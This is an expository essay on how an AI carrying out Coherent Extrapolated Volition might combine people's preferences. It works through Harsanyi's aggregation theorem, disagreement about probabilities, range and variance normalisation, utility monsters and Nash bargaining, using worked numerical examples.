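Alex Mennen applies the theorem to CEV in the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (2013). He assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences and concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other way of combining them can lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone.

Mennen starts from a different unanimity condition, that the AI strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Mennen also assumes that everyone shares a strict preference between at least one pair of options. Harsanyi's condition about indifference follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance. The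 AI therefore can't prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't prefer A to B, so it is indifferent.

Many people would also like the AI to value equality. Mennen answers that equality is good because people dislike risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this. Suppose Ann and Bob want opposite things, and each assigns 1 to getting their way and 0 to the other getting theirs. If both prefer a compromise to a coin flip over who gets their way, each values it above 0.5. With equal weights, its total is then more than 1, which beats letting either of them win. If each values the compromise at only 0.4, both prefer the coin flip, but an AI that gave equal outcomes a bonus of 0.3 would value the compromise at 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1 and impose it on them.

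One commenter replied that if someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, the right response is to ask which premise they reject. Another pointed out that real people don't satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This is less of a problem for CEV, since extrapolation might leave people with consistent preferences.

The premise that the AI maximises expected utility is more doubtful, because it conflicts with CEV's requirement that the AI be able to stay silent. An expected utility maximiser always ranks any two options, even if it ranks them equally. Adding "do nothing" as an option, which the AI would choose whenever its total is highest, wouldn't resolve the conflict, because choosing it would mean judging that inaction is best rather than giving no verdict.

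### What protecting the worse-off can cost

A commenter on the post defends adding utilities without assuming that the AI maximises expected utility. The argument instead requires that no other rule be better for everyone, judged before anyone knows which choices the AI will face.

Suppose x values three outcomes A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and y values them at 4, 1 and 0. An AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with a 50% chance of each. An AI that always protects the worse-off person picks B in both cases, because A leaves x with 0 and C leaves y with 0. Each person therefore expects a utility of 1. An AI that maximises the sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, because the total is then 4 instead of 2. Each person has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, and so expects 2.

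Both people would choose the AI that adds up utilities in advance, but once the question arrives, one of them will regret it. An AI that protected the worse-off could avoid the loss by applying its principle to the whole plan, since "A in the first case, C in the second" gives each person 2. But when it had to choose between A and B, its principle would require B, so it would have to violate that principle to stick to the plan.

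The example also depends on the weights. If y's utility counts more than three times as much as x's, the sum favours B over C as well as A over B. Then x expects only 0.5, less than under the protective rule. Maximising a weighted sum guarantees that no other rule is better for everyone, but some people may still do worse than they would under a particular alternative.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

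Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe people's choices between lotteries. The theorem's conditions don't connect these utilities to how well off people are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the gap with an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Giving two people 5 units of wellbeing each produces the same total wellbeing as giving one of them 10 and the other none, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. Adding these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse-off, which utilitarianism does not do. The theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk, and it yields utilitarianism only if people should be neutral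 about risks to their own wellbeing.

Weymark sharpened the objection in 1991. The squares of everyone's utilities, or any other numbers in the same order, would describe the same preferences, but the collective utility would no longer be a simple sum of those numbers. On this view, adding utilities reflects a convenient choice of numbers and has no moral significance.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of utilities, so that sum must rank all riskless outcomes the same way total wellbeing does. If people's wellbeing can vary independently, this is possible only if each person's utility is a fixed multiple of their wellbeing plus a constant. Square-root utilities fail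 this test, because changing two people's wellbeing from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 leaves total wellbeing the same but lowers total utility. So anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of wellbeing.

The question is then whether a utilitarian should respect unanimous attitudes to risk. Suppose the two people with square-root utilities can either have 4.5 units each for certain or take a single coin flip that gives both of them 10 or both nothing. Each prefers the certain 4.5. An observer who maximises expected total wellbeing prefers the coin flip, because its expected total is 10 rather than 9. Sen could say that this observer is still a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would call the conditions irrelevant.

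Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is mainly about words, because "wellbeing" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory and Harsanyi was therefore free to give it one. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it rescued Harsanyi's argument.

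The debate matters less for CEV than for utilitarianism, because CEV concerns what people would want, not how well off they would be. But it bears on the test that strong wishes count for more. Suppose Ann and Bob both feel that farmland is halfway between their best and worst outcomes. Ann is cautious and would give up farmland only for at least a 70% chance of her best outcome, while Bob would accept 50%. Harsanyi's sum counts farmland as 0.7 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, so her caution raises farmland's total. If Greaves is right, this may not be a distortion, because there may be no more accurate measure of their wishes.

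### When a coin flip seems fairer

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the condition that the collective preference must fit expected utility theory. Under that theory, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so it can never be better than all of them, as fairness sometimes seems to require. One commenter on Mennen's post gives the example of six people who all want the last slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair. But if they all count equally and like pie equally, the sum of their expected utilities is the same whether they roll the die or hand the slice to whoever is nearest. If one of them likes pie slightly more, the sum is highest when that person always gets the slice.

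One answer is to include people's own wishes about fairness in their utilities. Suppose each of the five who miss out loses 0.1 if there was no fair draw. Handing over the slice without a draw is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while rolling the die is worth 1. This suits CEV, which is meant to act on people's wishes rather than a designer's idea of fairness.

The problem remains even if the parties don't care about fairness. In another commenter's example, one agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 90% becomes staples. Without an AI, they would probably fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. The only way to leave neither worse off is a lottery, such as one with even odds. An AI that adds their utilities with equal weights is indifferent between the lottery and either certain outcome. If the weight on paperclips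 is even 1% higher, it makes paperclips for certain. The staple agent then expects 0 instead of 0.3, so it has good reason to stop anyone from building the AI.

According to the discussion, Yudkowsky suggested letting a coin flip determine the AI's utility function. The AI would maximise paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Each agent then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the resulting AI satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. This also avoids a problem for any AI that valued fair lotteries for their own sake. After its coin landed heads, such an AI would face the same choice between certain paperclips and another flip, and it would keep flipping unless it took past flips into account.

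The commenter who gave the example accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to choose the odds themselves and the AI then carries out the result without representing their joint preferences. This objection seems right, and it limits Mennen's conclusion. The finished AI may well maximise a weighted sum, but the paperclip and staple agents settle their conflict by choosing the odds, a choice Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover.

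### When people disagree about probabilities

So far, this section has assumed that everyone agrees on the odds. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem breaks down if people have different beliefs, as Pivato and Tchouante explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. A version of the fruit example shows why.

Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that the next decade will be wet, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Ann can choose between two gambles that each give her a banana if she wins and a coconut if she loses. She wins the first if the decade is wet, and the second with a chance of exactly 80%, set by a machine whose odds everyone knows. She is indifferent between them, and so is Bob, who gets a coconut whatever happens. The collective must therefore be indifferent too, so either the collective probability of a wet decade is 80% or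 Ann's weight is zero. Offering Bob the same choice, with the machine set to 20%, shows that either the collective probability is 20% or Bob's weight is zero. The probability can't be both, so at least one of them must have zero weight. The same argument works if Ann's probability is 51% and Bob's is 50%.

The problem remains when people are less definite about probabilities. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who treat several probability distributions as possible, some more plausible than others. The collective must still ignore somebody unless there is at least one distribution that everyone considers most plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that the collective may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one person does.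 Respecting everyone then requires that they all share the same probability distribution.

People can agree for incompatible reasons, so the natural response is to weaken the unanimity condition. Suppose the two duellists each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and not fighting at 0.6, and each thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. Both want to fight, but they can't both have the more than 60% chance of winning that would make fighting the better choice. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler restricted the condition to choices where everybody assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. The collective utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the collective probabilities are a weighted average of individual ones. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives a similar rule in which everyone's utilities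 are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose three horses are racing. Ann knows that horse 1 can't win and gives the others even chances. Bob knows that horse 2 can't win and also gives the others even chances. They agree that horse 3 has a 50% chance, but if they pooled what they know, they would be certain it will win. Averaging their probabilities keeps horse 3 at 50%. Franz Dietrich's alternative is a geometric average, which for two people means multiplying their probabilities for each horse, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives horse 3 a probability of 100%.

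Pivato and Tchouante argue that combining beliefs is a question about knowledge, combining utilities is a question of ethics, and one theorem shouldn't have to settle both. They use events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. Ann may expect a hot year and Bob a cold one, but each will give about a 50% chance that the fifth decimal digit of the average temperature is even. They apply the unanimity condition only to choices that depend on such events, in the limit as agreement becomes exact. This implies that the collective utility is a weighted sum, but places no constraint on the collective beliefs.

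Extrapolation might make this unnecessary. Mennen thought that differences in belief were not very relevant, because the AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone else. The unanimity condition could then refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI does. A commenter replied that this depends on whether people have the same *priors*, the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence.

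People given the same information can still have different beliefs. Suppose Ann starts 90% confident of some claim and Bob 10%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true. Ann's confidence rises to about 99%, and Bob's to about 53%. Much more evidence would bring them closer, but there may be very little evidence about what a civilisation would be like after ten thousand years. Mongin's result applies if any difference remains.

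Evaluating everyone's utilities with the AI's probabilities would remove the impossibility. That seems the best choice for CEV, but it has two drawbacks. The designers have to choose the AI's prior, and the AI's beliefs then override everyone else's, even on questions like whether there is a god, where people may not see their own view as a mistake to correct.

The AI must also separate each person's beliefs from their utilities, and their choices alone may not be enough to do this. Someone may turn down a bet that pays if war breaks out because they think war is unlikely, or because they think money would be useless in a war. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* points out that conditions that refer to people's beliefs make sense only if those beliefs are their actual reasons for choosing. An AI that could extrapolate what people want could presumably work out their reasons too.

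### Near-unanimity and the missing weights

An AI with imperfect estimates would probably violate the unanimity condition sometimes. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that the theorem still approximately holds if the violations are small. If the AI sometimes prefers an option that everybody finds no better than another, but never by more than ε on its own utility scale, then its utility function differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2.

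Whether a violation is small depends on the weights, though. Suppose eight billion people have equal weights, and the AI's utility runs from 0, if everyone gets their worst outcome, to 1, if everyone gets their best. Even a tolerance of one millionth would let the AI move 8,000 people from their best outcome to their worst with no gain to anyone else.

Harsanyi's conditions don't require equal weights. A dictatorship is a weighted sum in which one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. The strictest unanimity condition in the table excludes it, but allows weights of a billionth for everyone except the dictator. The size of a weight also means nothing until somebody has chosen the scale of each person's utility function. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the collective preference stays the same.

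The original theorem also concerns a single profile, so if one person's preferences changed, everybody's weights could change. Sen objected to this too. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) extends the theorem to all profiles by adding a form of Arrow's independence condition, under which the collective ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights must then apply to every profile. If swapping two people's utility functions must also leave the collective ranking unchanged, the weights are equal. But this version takes people's utility numbers as given, so it assumes they are already on one scale.

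The earlier example, in which a group of 51 can make a group of 49 serve them, shows how much the result depends on the scale. Everyone values being served at 1, living side by side at 0.9 and serving at 0. With equal weights, living side by side wins by 90 to 51, so adding utilities protects the 49, which majority rules did not. The 49 lose that protection if each member of the larger group counts for more than about 8.6 times as much as each member of the smaller one. If everyone valued living side by side at only 0.5, the 49 would have to serve even with equal weights, by 51 to 50.

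## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the scale of each person's utilities open, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome. In the valley, suppose that people who rank the three uses alike also have the same utility function:

| Number of people | Reserve (R) | Farmland (F) | Town (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

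Adding these numbers gives the town 6.50, farmland 6.44 and the reserve 4.50. But the scale from 0 to 1 was only a convention. If we double the numbers of the three people in the second row, farmland wins with 9.44, against 8 for the town. If we instead multiply the numbers of the four people by five, the reserve wins with 20.5, against 20.2 for farmland. Neither change affects anyone's preferences, so an AI can't work out from the utility functions alone which use has the highest total.

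The AI therefore needs interpersonal comparisons to add utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons of units (Ann gains twice as much from the town as Bob loses) from comparisons of levels (Ann would be better off in the town than Bob in the reserve). Adding utilities requires comparing only units, because adding a constant to one person's numbers changes every option's total by the same amount. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing only levels. Either kind of comparison allows rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions.

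### Strength of preference without comparison

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies when a method uses the relative strengths of each person's preferences but doesn't compare utilities between people.

One of the four values the reserve, farmland and the town at 1, 0.86 and 0, and a neighbour with the same ranking values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. The neighbour's preference for the reserve over farmland looks much stronger. Multiplying the first person's numbers by 6.43 and subtracting 5.43 gives 1, 0.1 and −5.43, which represent the same preferences as before. The two people now have identical numbers for the reserve and farmland, and differ only on the town. Under independence, the rule can't use the town's numbers when it ranks the other two, so it can use only which of the two each person prefers. The rule is then working from rankings again, and Arrow's proof applies.

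Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a related result that Paul Samuelson had conjectured. Their version also requires the collective output to be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. They added a continuity condition, roughly that small changes in people's utilities produce only small changes in the collective's, and reported that the result fails without it. According to Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, the theorem requires at least four options, and Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1980 that it does not require continuity. The two claims about continuity may differ because they rest on slightly different versions of the other conditions.

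An anonymous LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), used this theorem to argue against CEV, in response to lukeprog's suggestion that preferences with strengths would avoid Arrow's theorem. The post argued that Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem covers such preferences too, so an AI could avoid it only by modelling people without a continuity axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory includes. This seems to confuse von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, which concerns one person's preferences between lotteries, with Schmeidler and Kalai's continuity condition, which concerns the rule for combining people's preferences. If Hylland is right, dropping the condition on the rule wouldn't help anyway.

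The most popular reply, by the commenter Qiaochu_Yuan, was that Harsanyi's theorem seems more relevant. Qiaochu_Yuan also worked out that when an AI adds up utilities on a common scale, Schmeidler and Kalai's independence condition fails, because removing options can change the scale.

Suppose planners add a landfill to the list of uses for the valley. Seven people consider it exactly as bad as their current last choice. The five who want the town consider it worse than farmland by 2% of the distance between farmland and the town. If each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, the landfill scores 0 for those five, and farmland rises to about 0.02. Farmland then beats the town by 6.54 to 6.50, even though nobody wants the landfill and nobody has changed their mind about the other three uses.

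The reply is right about what matters for CEV. Harsanyi's theorem takes one profile and one set of options, so independence never comes up. Anyone who adds utilities has to give up independence at the next step, when they choose the scale. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) argues that this is unavoidable if comparisons between people are based on their preferences. To judge that Ann prefers R to F more strongly than Bob prefers F to R, we have to see how each of them ranks R and F against other things.

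Brandl and Brandt show that a rule that satisfies independence and treats people alike can work from their utility functions only if everyone sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With at least four options, the only such rule is approval voting, which chooses whatever the most people find acceptable.

### Range and variance

A *normalisation* is a method of rescaling different people's utility functions so that an AI can add them. *Range normalisation*, or the zero-one rule, puts everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

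v(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

*Variance normalisation* divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation s, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from their average m. With n options:

v(x) = u(x) / s, where s² = [(u(x₁) − m)² + … + (u(xₙ) − m)²] / n

In the valley, s is 0.442 for the four, 0.408 for the three and 0.450 for the five. The three have the smallest s because their middle option lies exactly halfway between the others, so dividing by s gives them slightly more weight than the rest. That is enough to change the winner:

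| Normalisation | Reserve | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 4.50 | 6.44 | 6.50 |
| Variance | 10.16 | 15.13 | 14.79 |

(Only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

Dhillon and Mertens give the classic argument for range normalisation. They weaken Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting the collective ranking depend on how intense people's preferences are, and prove that the only rule satisfying the weakened axioms is to range-normalise people's utilities and then add them. Their weakened independence axiom requires only that adding or removing a *redundant* option not change how the collective ranks the rest. An option is redundant if there is some lottery over the others that everyone finds exactly as good.

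The simplest redundant option is a copy. Suppose the planners list the reserve twice, under two names, and nobody cares which name it has. Everyone's best and worst options stay the same, so range normalisation still chooses the town. Under variance normalisation, the copy changes all the standard deviations and also the winner, even though the reserve had come last. The town now beats farmland by 15.93 to 15.49. Stuart Armstrong, who collaborated on variance normalisation, includes indifference to such cloning among the properties he checks in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*.

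Karni and Weymark derive range normalisation by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's axioms. The condition applies when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. On the resulting scale, two preferences are equally strong if each spans the same share of the distance between that person's worst and best options. Someone who doubts that these distances are comparable between people will doubt the condition too.

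Range normalisation is weak because extreme options set the scale, as the landfill did. Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) derives a fix from six axioms, which is to measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries that nobody could improve for one person without making another worse off. Since everyone finds the town at least as good as the landfill and eight people find it better, the landfill no longer affects the scale, and the town wins again. This fix would help CEV less than it helps the valley, because any option that even one person likes best is on the frontier, and among eight billion people somebody may favour almost any future.

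### The case for variance

The main argument for variance normalisation comes from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory its due weight, but they also intend the method for comparing different people's utilities. They judge a normalisation by whether it gives everyone an equal say.

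Their case against range normalisation uses the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to her door, and lying would save her family. The ban sorts actions into only two classes, so lying is at the bottom of its scale. The utilitarian scale runs down to ten billion lives of agony, so a few deaths hardly register on it. After range normalisation, Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence in the ban were only one in a hundred million.

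The same thing would happen with people. Suppose a believer considers every future that breaks a certain religious rule worthless and every other future perfect. Everyone else's scale runs from the worst torment imaginable to the best possible life, so two ordinary futures may differ by only 0.001. The believer then counts as much as a thousand other people on any question that involves the rule.

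One argument for normalising by variance is geometric. We can treat a person's utilities as a point in a space with one coordinate per option. People who are indifferent between all the options lie on the line where every coordinate is equal, and they have no influence on which option has the highest sum. Distance from that line is then a natural measure of influence, and ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other ways of measuring distance give other normalisations. For example, using only the largest difference in any single coordinate gives range normalisation.

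Voting power gives a further argument for equalising variance. Suppose we give one person slightly more weight, without knowing what anybody else wants. The chance that this flips the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that person's scale. The person's gain from the flip is the same gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so people with equal variance have equal expected gains. If we count only the chance of changing the outcome, the argument instead supports equalising the average gap.

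In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong writes that the search for a principled normalisation in a certain sense failed, because it found no clear winner. He also notes that every non-dictatorial normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition depends on irrelevant alternatives and is vulnerable to lying.

### Which options set the scale

An AI could normalise separately for each choice, using only the options available at the time. But when there are just two options, both methods give everyone who isn't indifferent the same gap between the two utilities, so adding up utilities becomes a majority vote. That brings back the majority cycle in the valley. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of this statistical kind can produce cycles if applied one choice at a time.

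They prefer to normalise once, across all the options the decision-maker might ever face. For CEV, this means normalising across all possible futures, so somebody has to decide what counts as one future.

### The person who wants exactly one future

Thomas Cederborg objected to majority rules because a united 51% gets whatever it wants. He has also objected to variance normalisation, arguing that it gives enormous weight to people who care about one very specific outcome.

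Variance normalisation can give some people much more weight than others. Suppose there are n possible futures, and Ann values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. Her average utility is 1/n and her variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n). After normalisation, the gap between her preferred future and any other is n/√(n − 1), or about √n when n is large. Bob values half the futures at 1 and the other half at 0, so his standard deviation is 1/2 and his gap is 2.

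If eight billion people like Bob all oppose Ann's future, their combined stake is 16 billion. With 3 × 10²⁰ possible futures, Ann's stake is about 17 billion, so the AI gives her what she wants. Just 68 independent yes-or-no details about the world give about that many possible futures.

Hardly anyone cares about a single outcome and nothing else. Suppose Ann also has ordinary wishes, and the utility she gets from them has a standard deviation of 0.001 across futures, on the scale where her special future is worth 1. Her stake drops to about 1,000. She alone can no longer outweigh humanity, but 16 million people with the same obsession could, and they would be only 0.2% of the population.

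Variance normalisation gives Ann extra influence over choices that involve her future, but almost none over choices that don't. This might be fair over a long series of varied choices, and the voting-power argument relies on averaging over decisions in just this way. But an AI carrying out CEV might choose only once, from all possible futures, including Ann's. Her extra influence would then not be offset by choices in which she has little say.

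Several other normalisations fare worse:

| What the normalisation equalises | Ann's stake | Bob's stake | Futures needed for Ann to outweigh eight billion Bobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | about √n | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average gap between two random options | about n/2 | 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average distance from the median option | n | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Range | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

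Range normalisation avoids the objection completely, because nobody's stake can exceed 1. But it is vulnerable to people with all-or-nothing views, such as the religious believer. If ordinary differences are worth 0.001 to everyone else, about 0.1% of humanity with such views can outweigh the rest. Both methods favour people with unusually shaped preferences, and in these examples it takes a similar number of them to outweigh everyone else. Still, range normalisation seems safer for CEV, because one person can never defeat everybody and the result doesn't depend on how many near-identical futures somebody has listed.

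### Counting the futures differently

Variance normalisation might still work if the AI didn't count every future equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by a prior probability, fixed before any evidence comes in, so that the scale doesn't shift as the decision-maker learns more. If the futures Ann wants make up a fraction q of the total weight, her stake is 1/√(q(1 − q)). Her stake is 2 if q is one half, about 10 if q is 1%, and 1,000 if q is one millionth.

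This removes the problem with copies, as long as the copies share the original's weight, but it doesn't remove Cederborg's objection. The weights add up to 1, so among n futures at least one has a weight of 1/n or less. Anyone who wants only that future has a stake of at least about √n, whatever the weights are.

Lumping futures together helps. If the AI recognises only 100 kinds of future, all with the same weight, nobody's stake in a choice between two of them can exceed about 14. The highest stake belongs to someone who loves one kind, hates another and puts the rest exactly halfway between. That person counts as much as seven Bobs, which seems tolerable. But someone has to draw up the list of 100, and people who care about differences between futures of the same kind would have no say on them. Under variance normalisation, the choice of list could affect the outcome more than anything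 people want.

### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gets so much more out of everything than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Nozick's monster has enormous utilities to begin with, whereas Ann becomes a utility monster only through the normalisation.

In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI added people's utility functions and ignored scaling. The commenter gwern replied that it would run into utility monsters, and that people would have a large incentive to become one. Normalisation is the obvious defence. It would also defeat the trick that roystgnr described in 2011, in which people multiply all their own utilities. This multiplies the range and standard deviation of those utilities by the same factor, so dividing by either would cancel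 the change.

They would also cancel a real difference. Suppose Carol would find even her worst future bearable, while Dan's would be agony for him. Range normalisation gives both of them a scale from 0 to 1. This may be fair, but it doesn't measure how much the choice matters to each of them, and under CEV strong wishes should count for more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a normalisation could describe how people's preferences actually compare, prevent people with very strong preferences from having too much sway, or supply a workable scale where there is no fact about how preferences compare. They don't commit to any of these purposes.

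The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only the strength of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities. Even so, the comparison may be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who finds only caviar satisfactory. On the zero-one scale, going without caviar might lower the first person's utility by 0.1 and the second person's by 1, so the caviar goes to the person with the expensive taste.

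In that discussion, Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on bringing futures about or preventing them. Nobody could be a utility monster, because nobody could outspend anyone else. Independence would fail for a defensible reason, because removing a threatening option would mean people no longer had to pay to stop it.

Whether the auction would stop Ann depends on the bidding rules, which Yudkowsky didn't specify. If people had to spread their money over all the futures in proportion to how far each one lies from their median, Ann would put everything on one future and Bob would have almost nothing to bid against it. This rule is equivalent to equalising the average distance from the median, the worst method in the table. If people could instead save their money for futures that could realistically win, two people like Bob would be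 enough to outbid her.

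## Bargaining and the moral parliament

Yudkowsky's auction gives everyone the same amount to spend, so nobody has to decide how much Ann's gain is worth compared with Bob's loss. Bargaining theory avoids this comparison in another way. It looks for a deal that each party would rather accept than refuse, using only each person's own utility function and a *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get if bargaining failed.

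### Concern for everyone, or a settlement

Whether CEV should have a disagreement point depends on what the aggregation step is for. One commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* favoured the view that CEV is about cooperation, bargaining and politics rather than altruism, because builders who only wanted to be altruistic could extrapolate their own volition, which would include their concern for other people.

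If the step expresses impartial concern, the AI should do whatever is best for people overall, regardless of what each of them could have had without it. Harsanyi's sum fits this view. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that the option with the highest total stays the same wherever the disagreement point lies, so some people may do worse than if they had refused.

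If the step is a settlement, its purpose is to give people a reason not to fight over the AI. The same commenter argued that anyone the AI would make worse off has an incentive to shut the project down. Another replied that the AI could still make some people worse off, as long as nobody could tell in advance who they would be. The first commenter agreed, but only if people couldn't work this out even from every detail of the design, since otherwise they would study the design before deciding whether to sabotage the project.

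A settlement of this kind gives the most to those who could do the most damage. A commenter on Arbital's page uses this to argue against equal weights. Giving every living person the same share would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which is a poor way to avoid conflict. Someone whose only goal was to avoid conflict would weight people by their power and give newborn babies no weight. The proposal on Arbital's page is meant to avoid fights over world domination, but it also includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because ignoring powerless people would be unkind.

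A bargaining rule doesn't have to reflect real power, though. Kıbrıs notes that a rule can be used to predict what negotiators will do or, as an arbitrator would use it, to prescribe a good compromise. CEV would use it in the second way, with an imagined bargain among equals. The designers would then have to choose the disagreement point themselves.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer for two people. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can gain by cooperating but want to cooperate in different ways. Write u₁ and u₂ for their utilities and d₁ and d₂ for what they get if they disagree. Among the options and lotteries that leave neither below the disagreement point, the solution is the one that maximises the product of their gains:

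(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- *Pareto optimality.* No available option or lottery would be better for one person without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the two people's situations are mirror images, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the zero or the unit of somebody's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
- *Contraction independence.* If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still chosen.

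The last condition, often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", concerns what happens when options are removed, whereas Arrow's condition of the same name concerns what happens when people's preferences change.

Suppose two people divide one unit of land. The first values a share x at x. The second gets the rest and values it at √(1 − x), so to the second person a quarter of the land is worth half as much as all of it. If they don't agree, both get nothing, which each values at 0. Nash's solution maximises the product of their values, x√(1 − x), or equivalently its square, x²(1 − x). The slope of the square is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3, so the first person gets two thirds of the land.

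This example also shows why the four conditions lead to the product. If we multiply the first person's utilities by 1.5 and the second's by about 1.73, Nash's solution gives each of them a utility of 1. By scale invariance, this doesn't change which outcome is chosen. No available division or lottery now has a total utility above 2. If one did, a lottery that gave a small chance of it and otherwise Nash's solution would have a product above 1, but the highest possible product is 1.

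Suppose the two people could instead have any pair of utilities that total 2 or less, down to some low limit. This larger set of options is symmetric, so the first two conditions require an outcome of 1 for each person. The larger set contains all the real options, and 1 for each is one of them, so by contraction independence that is also the outcome when only the real options are available.

On the new scale, Nash's solution also has the highest total. Bargaining therefore picks the same division as a Harsanyi-style weighted sum, with weights that come from the bargaining situation. One commenter on the Harsanyi post warned against concluding that bargaining is only a form of adding, since in the same sense every calculation that yields a whole number above 1 "reduces" to multiplying primes.

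### Moving the disagreement point

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It finds the best result each person could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, then moves both people the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their own best results. In the land example, both fractions run from 0 to 1, so the rule sets x equal to √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.62.

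The two bargaining rules and the plain sum respond differently to changes in the example. The table shows the first person's share:

| Rule | Original case | First person's disagreement point is 0.25 | First person's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Sum of utilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

In the third column, the first person has a fallback worth a quarter of the land. The Nash solution now maximises (x − 0.25)√(1 − x), which gives x = 3/4. The division that maximises the sum is unchanged, because the total is still highest where √(1 − x) = 1/2. The sum depends on the scale of the utilities but not on the fallback, whereas the bargaining rules depend on the fallback but not on the scale.

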